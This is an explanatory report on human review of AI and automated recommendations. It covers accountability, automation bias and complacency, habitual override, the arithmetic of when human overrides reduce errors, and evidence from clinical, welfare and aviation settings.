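# Acting on AI recommendations: accountability, uncritical acceptance and habitual override

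## The person between a recommendation and a decision

In human review of machine recommendations, a computer system proposes what to do in a particular case and a person, the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. A reviewer who acts against the recommendation overrides it. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and armed forces all use this arrangement, which is older than modern AI. Legal writers usually speak of a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use the phrase for anyone who takes part in one particular decision alongside an algorithm. They deliberately do not require that the person be effective, so a reviewer who approves every output without reading it is still in the loop.

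The work varies from job to job. A radiologist examines a brain scan that software has flagged as a possible haemorrhage and must decide whether to report a bleed. A credit officer receives a loan application with a score, a suggested refusal and a letter from the applicant explaining last year's missed payments. A caseworker on a child-protection line listens to a neighbour's report while a screen shows a risk rating for the family. Call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a statistical model of this kind, the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, since August 2016 when deciding how to respond to reports of suspected abuse or neglect.

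In all these jobs the reviewer and the system have different information. Allegheny's staff used to search many separate records by hand during intake, and a model can weigh them all at once. But records leave things out. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the health-policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer points out that medical models mostly analyse electronic files, which do not show how a patient walks or answers questions.

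### Systems that advise and systems that act unless stopped

Designs differ most in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Engineers have long placed these designs on a ten-level scale of automation, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) traces to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes the levels. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person.

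Inagaki (2018) draws the important line between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, a computer acts only on a person's explicit instruction. From level 6, it can act without permission, and the person may have five or ten seconds to object. One of Inagaki's examples is the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend but cannot fly the manoeuvre itself. A pilot may disregard an instruction they judge plainly wrong, such as to descend when the aircraft is already very low. Inagaki's example of level 6 is the Airbus A350's response to a sudden loss of cabin pressure.

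The popular labels are a poor guide to this difference. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses "in the loop" only for systems that take no action without a person's approval, and "on the loop" for systems that act independently while a person monitors them and gives guidance. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) uses "over the loop" for a hospital triage model whose output a nurse must approve before anything happens. Crootof and colleagues also apply "in the loop" to some supervisors. A credit officer could be "in the loop" or "on the loop", because *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts automated lending as "on the loop" as long as people can override the decisions afterwards.

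Allegheny's tool comes close to making some decisions itself, although a person formally makes them all. According to Allegheny County (2024), when the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the software shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and sets the decision to "screen in", meaning investigate. When the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the software sets it to "screen out". Supervisors can change either setting and regularly do. They face no time limit, but they have to act only if they disagree with the setting. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the automatic screen-in as a default, not an obligation. Staff followed it for 61% of the referrals that carried it between December 2016 and November 2018.

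### Four possible outcomes

That 61% does not measure whether the staff were right when they followed the default or when they departed from it. Judging that requires knowing, for each case, whether the output was right and what the reviewer did with it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | A correct decision | A good recommendation goes to waste |
| **Output is wrong** | The error goes through | The reviewer catches the error |

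Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong, so an ideal reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false-override rate of zero. Similarly, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test of how well people working with AI catch errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

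Scientific American reports a case that belongs in the bottom right cell. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. He refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The alert may have been right about the infection, but by Hart's account the treatment that followed from it was wrong for this patient. He had to override a colleague's instruction as well as the alert.

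A simple example makes the table easier to count with. Suppose a radiology department puts 1,000 scans through a system that labels each one "abnormal" or "clear", and the system reads 5% of them wrongly. It is then right on 950 scans and wrong on 50, and nothing on the screen shows the radiologist which are which. Because only two labels exist, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. (A dose or a loan amount is less forgiving, since the reviewer can replace one wrong figure with another.)

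A radiologist who accepts everything ends the day with 950 correct readings, a catch rate of zero and a false-override rate of zero. One who overrides every fifth scan, whatever it shows, can expect to catch 10 of the 50 errors and wrongly override 190 of the 950 correct readings, which leaves 770 correct. The second radiologist looks more independent but is far less accurate. The number of overrides is also a poor measure of performance, because fifty overrides could remove every error or could all fall on correct readings and reduce the total to 900. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) likewise warns that a record of human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct.

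### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Researchers still describe these patterns in terms that the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley set out before modern AI existed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish four ways in which people deal with automated systems:

- **Use** is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk all influence it, and people differ so much that it is hard to predict.
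- **Misuse** is relying on automation too much.
- **Disuse** is neglecting automation or relying on it too little.
- **Abuse** is the work of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for what this does to the performance of the people around it.

Rubber-stamping, or approving recommendations without examining them, is a form of misuse. Parasuraman and Riley link misuse to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Researchers call the first automation complacency, which is monitoring a usually reliable system too little to notice when it fails. They call the second automation bias, which is giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants.

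Habitual override is a form of disuse in which a person rejects recommendations by reflex, so that the rejection rate hardly depends on whether they are right, as with the radiologist who overrides the recommendation on every fifth scan. According to Parasuraman and Riley, the usual cause of disuse is false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. When the condition is very rare, even a fairly accurate system will produce mostly false alarms.

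*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats misuse and disuse as opposite failures, and in one respect they are. But in the table, a rubber-stamping reviewer's decisions fill both cells of the left column, a habitual overrider's fill much of the right one, and neither reviewer is responding to the difference between the rows. Each will sometimes be correct by luck, so a single good outcome is little evidence that a reviewer examined anything.

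Abuse matters for blame because it means the failure began with someone other than the reviewer. Parasuraman and Riley observe that it tends to leave operators with whatever duties the automation has not taken over, and that it can promote both misuse and disuse. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, described a possible example to Scientific American. Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which pulls them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente, which runs the hospital, replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that decisions remain with the care teams. If nurses there came to dismiss alerts too quickly, the fault would lie at least partly in the policy.

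### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When a decision goes wrong, asking who was responsible can mean asking about moral responsibility, accountability or liability. Moral responsibility means that it is appropriate to praise or blame someone for the decision. Accountability means having to explain and justify the decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability means that the law can require someone to pay compensation or be punished for harm. One person may bear all three, or they may fall on different people.

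Suppose a hospital buys a dosing tool from a software company. The company is the provider because it builds the system, and the hospital is the deployer because it puts the system to use. The software has a fault that makes it recommend doses that are too high for patients with weak kidneys, and nobody at the hospital tested it on such patients. Hospital rules require nurses to enter the patient's details and give the dose on the screen. A nurse does this for one such patient. The dose is high but within the range the nurse has seen before, and it harms the patient.

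The nurse is accountable for giving the drug and signing the chart, and a manager or a professional regulator can demand an explanation. If the explanation is good, the nurse deserves little or no blame, and moral responsibility lies more with whoever skipped the test or released the faulty software. Depending on the country's law, the hospital, the company or both may be liable, and a court might order an organisation to pay even though no individual inside it behaved badly. If the nurse had instead noticed that the dose was ten times the usual one and given it anyway, the nurse would plainly be to blame, though the hospital might still owe the patient the same compensation.

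Crootof and colleagues propose that a reviewer can fairly be held responsible only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A doctor who treats software as one source among several, and keeps authority over the diagnosis, would normally meet these conditions. The nurse in the first version of the story had the power to refuse but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. Real hospitals can leave staff in a similar position. Scientific American notes that AI tools, unlike drugs, have no single gatekeeper, that hospitals must often validate the tools themselves, and that clinicians still have to deal with the consequences of alerts that are hard to explain.

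### Why organisations keep a person in the decision

An organisation could avoid all of this by letting the system decide alone, but many rules forbid it. Crootof and colleagues cite the scholar Ben Green, who counted more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. They also find that policymakers rarely state what the person is for, and they list nine possible purposes themselves. Some have little to do with the quality of decisions, such as protecting jobs or showing that someone has responded to automation. Most public arguments for human oversight rely on three of the nine.

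The most obvious reason to put a person between a recommendation and a decision is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and began seizing the tax refunds and wages of those who did not reply. No person was involved at any step. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the reviewers helped, and an error rate of almost half is still very bad. To settle a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

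A person can also hear the case of whoever the decision affects. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. Only someone who knows the patient can correct for that. Many people also think it is disrespectful to send someone to prison or dismiss them from a job without anyone listening to them or giving reasons. European law gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review.

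The remaining purpose is to have someone answerable. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, quotes a 1979 IBM training manual, which states that "A computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Bonderud also quotes the consultant Guy Pearce, who warns that when accountability is spread across an organisation, often nobody is accountable in the end. Naming a reviewer avoids that problem, at least formally.

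These aims can conflict. Allegheny County adopted its score partly because staff decisions varied too much. An analysis found that staff had been screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If supervisors are free to consider a family's particular circumstances, that variation can return. Crootof and colleagues suggest that in criminal sentencing, the value of facing a human judge might justify keeping one even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately.

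A person can also be blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. Crootof and colleagues recount that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequence. Researchers call a person blamed in this way a moral crumple zone.

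Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which purpose a reviewer serves, because each purpose requires different powers. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain a decision must understand how the system reached it but need not be able to change it, and one who is there only to take the blame needs neither ability.

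## When a reviewer should follow, check or override

Appropriate reliance describes the result of perfect review but gives a reviewer no method for achieving it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition lacks a statistical basis. In their account, a reviewer estimates how likely the recommendation is to be right and decides whether to expect a better result from following it than from following their own judgement. A radiologist who accepts a label that is 99% likely to be right has made a good decision, even if the label later proves wrong.

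The remaining practical questions are whether a reviewer's overrides do more good than harm over many cases and what justifies an override in a single case.

### When review reduces errors

Call the system's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and the false-override rate f. The reviewer fixes a share c × e of all outputs and breaks a share f × (1 − e). In a yes-or-no task, review reduces errors only if

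c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the radiology department, the system gets 50 labels wrong and 950 right. A radiologist who catches 60% of the errors fixes 30. If the same radiologist also overrides 5% of the right labels, that adds about 48 new errors, and the department ends the day with about 68 errors instead of 50. Even a low rate of false overrides adds many errors because there are 19 right labels for every wrong one. The radiologist would break even by overriding about 3.2% of the right labels (30 divided by 950).

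The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. In the table, the radiologist's catch rate stays at 60% and the false-override rate at 5%, and only the system changes. Figures are rounded and given per 1,000 scans.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Broken | Errors after review | Break-even false-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 | 15% |
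| 5% | 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 50 | 54 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 0.06% |

The radiologist removes 80 errors with the worst system but adds about 49 with the best. Real reviewers would not keep the same rates with every system, and might learn to override a better one less often. But their catch rate may also fall, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026).

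Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a more general version of this condition and apply it to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Two of the studies show that a catch rate can mislead by itself. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of their AI's errors but also overrode 20% of its correct outputs. They fixed 203 errors and introduced 249, so they did worse than the AI alone. Endoscopists judging video clips of bowel lesions corrected only 42% of their AI's errors, but they did better than the AI alone because they overrode just 5.5% of its correct outputs, fixing 1,199 errors and introducing 424.

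In three of the seven studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues suggest that the other four fell into a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts are at least as consistent with the opposite problem, clinicians rejecting correct advice. In the knee study, one of those four, radiologists kept a mistaken diagnosis after seeing a correct one from the AI 238 times, and gave up a correct diagnosis for a mistaken one only 21 times. The other three show the same imbalance.

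### The cost of each error and the cost of a check

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If accepting a wrong output does harm A and overriding a right one does harm B, review reduces total harm when c × e × A exceeds f × (1 − e) × B. The radiologist whose review raised the number of errors from 50 to 68 would still reduce total harm if A were more than about 1.6 times B.

When an AI labels a brain scan "clear", wrongly accepting the label misses a bleed, while wrongly overriding it leads only to a needless follow-up. For "abnormal", the reverse is true. Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as a needless follow-up. The radiologist should then override "clear" whenever the chance that it is wrong is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, and override "abnormal" only when that chance is above 20 in 21, or about 95%. A good radiologist would therefore override "clear" more often than "abnormal",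 and many of the overrides would turn out to be unnecessary.

A reviewer can often also look further before deciding, for example by opening the patient's earlier scans. This takes time, so it is worth doing only in some cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for entries that software reads from financial documents. A person should review an entry if the probability that the software read it correctly is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the probability that the entry is still wrong after review, k is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If r is 2%, a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 96%. If an error costs $20, it drops to 88%. The radiologist in the example leaves 6.75% of labels wrong, so by this rule reviewing an average label would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

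In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long a person should spend checking an AI-written draft. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. If a draft contains an error, each minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it, which saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking therefore saves more time than it takes, on average, only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

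An ideal checker in this model works until only 0.85% of drafts would still go out with an error. A better system lets that checker finish sooner, but it doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its own error rate falls below 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that it has done so takes 352 consecutive audited drafts without an error. Trusting the system too much is also a worse mistake than trusting it too little. When the system errs often, a checker who believes it errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses about 33 once the later damage is counted. One who believes it errs ten times more often than it does wastes about 7 minutes. Lijo assumes that checking never spoils correct work. Without that assumption, the system would have to err more often before checking was worthwhile.

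### Measuring reliance

A reviewer's results depend on how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how willing they are to override. Peh and colleagues separate the two using signal detection theory, in which each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between how suspicious wrong and right outputs look on average, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer overrides.

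The radiologist with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false-override rate has a d′ of about 1.9. If this person is equally good at telling errors from correct labels but waits for stronger suspicion before overriding, so that the false-override rate falls to 1%, the catch rate in the standard model falls to about 33%. The radiologist then fixes about 17 errors and makes about 10 correct labels wrong. This reduces the total number of errors from 50 to 43, so the review, which was harmful at the 5% false-override rate, is now useful.

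Being more reluctant to follow the AI does not make up for failing to recognise when it is wrong, though. Guo and colleagues separate the losses a reviewer incurs by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from those incurred by following it in the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suggested that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed that.

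*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Some common measures do not capture it. The agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, is high both for a careful reviewer of an excellent system and for someone who accepts everything a terrible system recommends. Trust questionnaires measure an attitude, and people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

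About half of the 22 studies compare accepted and rejected advice with the right answers, much as the catch rate and false-override rate do. But a reviewer who reaches the right answer alone and happens to match the AI has not shown any skill in judging its advice. Another ten studies therefore record a first answer before showing the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two resulting measures:

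- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

These measures require the reviewer's first answer, which many workplaces never record. Also, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, so they provide little evidence about experts such as radiologists or credit officers.

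### Broken legs

A reviewer needs some way to tell that a particular output is wrong. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules and concluded that the rules would never do worse. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) explains that this claim covered only problems with a few possible outcomes, in which the clinician and the rule had the same fixed data. A clinician in that position can differ from the rule only in how they weigh those data.

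In Meehl's best-known example of a justified override, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so the observer should overrule it. The dialysis catheter that the nurse Adam Hart noticed was a similar fact. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) suggests that information that an algorithm lacks may explain why people still make most high-stakes predictions, even though algorithms have often outperformed experts since Meehl's time. In emergency triage, for instance, clinicians may know things about a patient that nobody has entered in the data.

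Most clues are less decisive than a broken leg. Suppose the radiologist notices a slight blur, and blurs are twice as common on scans the system misreads as on scans it reads correctly. The chance that the label is wrong then rises from 5% to about 10%. That is a good reason to look again but usually a poor reason to override, unless the label is "clear" and a missed bleed would be far worse than a needless follow-up. An override would be more likely right than wrong only if the clue were more than 19 times as common on misread scans as on correctly read ones.

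People tend to act on much weaker clues. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues, quoted in CogSci Summaries, wrote that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" and would be more accurate if they always followed the formula. The section on habitual override covers judges and managers who depart from recommendations.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call screeners on a child-maltreatment hotline whose software sometimes displayed an incorrect risk score. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that they did not override by reflex. It does not show that they fixed more errors than they introduced, because that also depends on how often they overrode correct scores.

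### Do people and AI do better together?

If reviewers often had such information and used it well, a person working with an AI should outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

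*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights that this average covers two opposite results. Combining people with AI brought a gain of 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of those experiments used older systems that sort cases into categories.

The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, this time by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided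 the work may also have differed in other ways.

Clinical studies show similar results. Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 of them in 2025 and, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* emphasizes the review's finding that AI generally helped clinicians, and adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

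### The argument for AI without a physician

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) draw on this evidence in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who is there to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They believe medicine is close to that point in five kinds of mental work: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect physicians to reject good advice, and to lose skill as they use AI more. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the four authors have commercial interests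 in the outcome: Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

In one study, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76%. But much of that gap may have come from how the physicians used the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave the same written cases to 70 physicians with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 85% when they saw its opinion before answering and 82% when they saw it afterwards. The model alone averaged 87%. The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for the model, and it found no evidence that physicians using the model did better than the model alone. Among physicians who answered first, consulting the AI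 raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

Physicians and AI might still outperform AI alone if their recommendations were combined better. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with AI help scored below leading models alone, and often left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI, because each caught things that the other missed.

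Average scores may not settle the matter, because a system can have the highest accuracy and still cause the most harm if its few errors are severe ones that a physician would have caught. Medical Economics notes that language models remain unpredictable in some adversarial tests. But physicians also make serious errors, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help reduced the number of very low-scoring cases. The argument for keeping a physician therefore depends on whether physicians catch the AI's worst errors, which average scores don't measure.

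A more serious problem is that most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases. A written case gives the physician and the model the same facts, much as in Meehl's original comparison, and so removes the main advantage that a person at the bedside might have. It also measures performance on a task, which may not predict what happens to patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI tool improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial shows that better scores on written work may not make patients healthier, but it does not show that AI alone would do worse, because the tool assisted clinicians.

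The American Medical Association also defends the physician's role on grounds that include human connection and stewardship of the technology, alongside clinical judgement, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). These are real purposes, but a physician can comfort a patient, explain a diagnosis and listen to objections without having the power to change the diagnosis. If physicians are to keep that power because it makes diagnoses more accurate, their overrides must correct more errors than they introduce.

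## Automation complacency: too little checking of a reliable system

A reviewer can override an error only after noticing it, and people tend to stop looking for errors in a system that rarely makes any, which is called automation complacency. In aviation, "complacency" sounds like a criticism of the pilot. According to *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US incident-reporting scheme, defines it as "self-satisfaction" that can lead to a loss of vigilance when someone assumes without good reason that all is well.

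Researchers often use "complacency" more narrowly. *Examining Computer-Science Students' Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code* describes it as insufficient monitoring by someone whose attention is elsewhere, which separates it from automation bias. Suppose software labels a brain scan "clear" although it shows a small bleed. A complacent radiologist barely looks at the images because the labels have been right for months. A radiologist with automation bias studies the images and notices a bright patch, but accepts "clear" because the label seems like better evidence. Both approve the wrong label, and the hospital's records may not show which error occurred.

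Complacency also differs from trust, which is an attitude. A nurse may distrust a monitor and still be too busy to look at it, and an inspector who trusts a machine may check it every hour because the rules require it. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants performed better when their automation was more reliable, but their trust did not follow the changes in reliability. Trust can also shift within seconds. Drivers in *How Can I Trust You?* trusted their car's automation less after it failed, but their trust was already rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended. A single trust questionnaire at the end of a shift would therefore be a poor measure of how closely someone had been watching.

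Watching for rare events is hard work, so laziness is a poor explanation too. Grier (2003) describes studies in which people on a long watch became restless, tired and sleepy and developed headaches. These findings fit the view that people miss signals because prolonged effort drains their capacity to pay attention.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to leave people with work they cannot do well. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

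The argument begins with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and automate as much as they can. This leaves the operator with the remaining tasks, mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

Even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control.

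An operator who does pay attention may still be unable to judge what the computer is doing, and Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to run the process, it is unclear why it should be good enough to correct the computer.

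Taking over is no easier. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. These skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

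This problem is easy to miss at first because the people monitoring a newly automated plant used to run it by hand. Their successors will never have done so. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Operators did not necessarily welcome having less to do. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

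Some of this applies less well to the reviewers in this report. A credit officer has to decide on every application, rather than watch a display on which nothing happens, and may have time to read the file. The difficulty of judging a system that outperforms its reviewer applies more directly. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when the AI was better than the people working with it, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

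### Where attention goes

People get worse at detecting errors during a long watch, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. Rare errors are also harder to catch at any point in the watch, because a person who expects few errors must be more suspicious before acting.

Hospital data show a similar decline over a working day, though the cause is less certain. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 procedures in Montreal. In their first three procedures of the day, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 49.9% of patients when they used the AI and 39.4% when they did not. From the fourth procedure onwards, the AI gave no advantage, with rates of 39.9% with it and 40.9% without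 it.

Ordinary tiredness does not easily explain this decline, because doctors working without AI did as well late in the day as early. The study attributes it to alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after many false or useless ones. The doctors using AI may also have searched less carefully for growths that it failed to mark, which would be complacency. Detection rates alone cannot distinguish alert fatigue from complacency.

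A person's other tasks matter at least as much as time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people perform a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

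After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant. So people were able to see the failures, but missed them when they had other work to do and nothing about the automation prompted them to look again.

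The effect did not depend simply on the automation being good. Some participants with automation of constant reliability had a system that missed many malfunctions, which gave them good reason to watch it closely. A system whose performance visibly varies may keep people checking in a way that a steady one does not, even if the steady one is poor.

Reports from real flights also show the effect of competing work. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported between 1986 and 1992, in which failure to monitor was the biggest problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation, a separate category, accounted for fewer cases. Distraction also played a part in a 1972 accident near Miami, when the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so absorbed in a problem with a landing-gear light that they did not notice the aircraft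 descending.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and presented a model in which complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Its strength depends on the person, the situation and the automation together. They see complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of similar attentional processes. A person may fail to look at the evidence at all, or may look at it with too little attention for it to affect the decision.

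They also found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if attention is the cause, because checking a reliable system during practice rarely finds anything, and a person who skips a check usually sees no harm from it. Gawron mentions an experiment in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

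Individuals still differ in how well they monitor automation. In another experiment that Gawron describes, 40 students monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency were worse at both monitoring and tracking. They had therefore not simply moved their effort from monitoring to tracking, so competition between tasks does not fully explain their poorer monitoring.

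### How little checking is too little?

The word "complacent" implies that a person should have checked more, which may be unfair. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki, who objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. If failures are rare and every check takes time from other work, a sensible person will check only occasionally and so will miss some failures.

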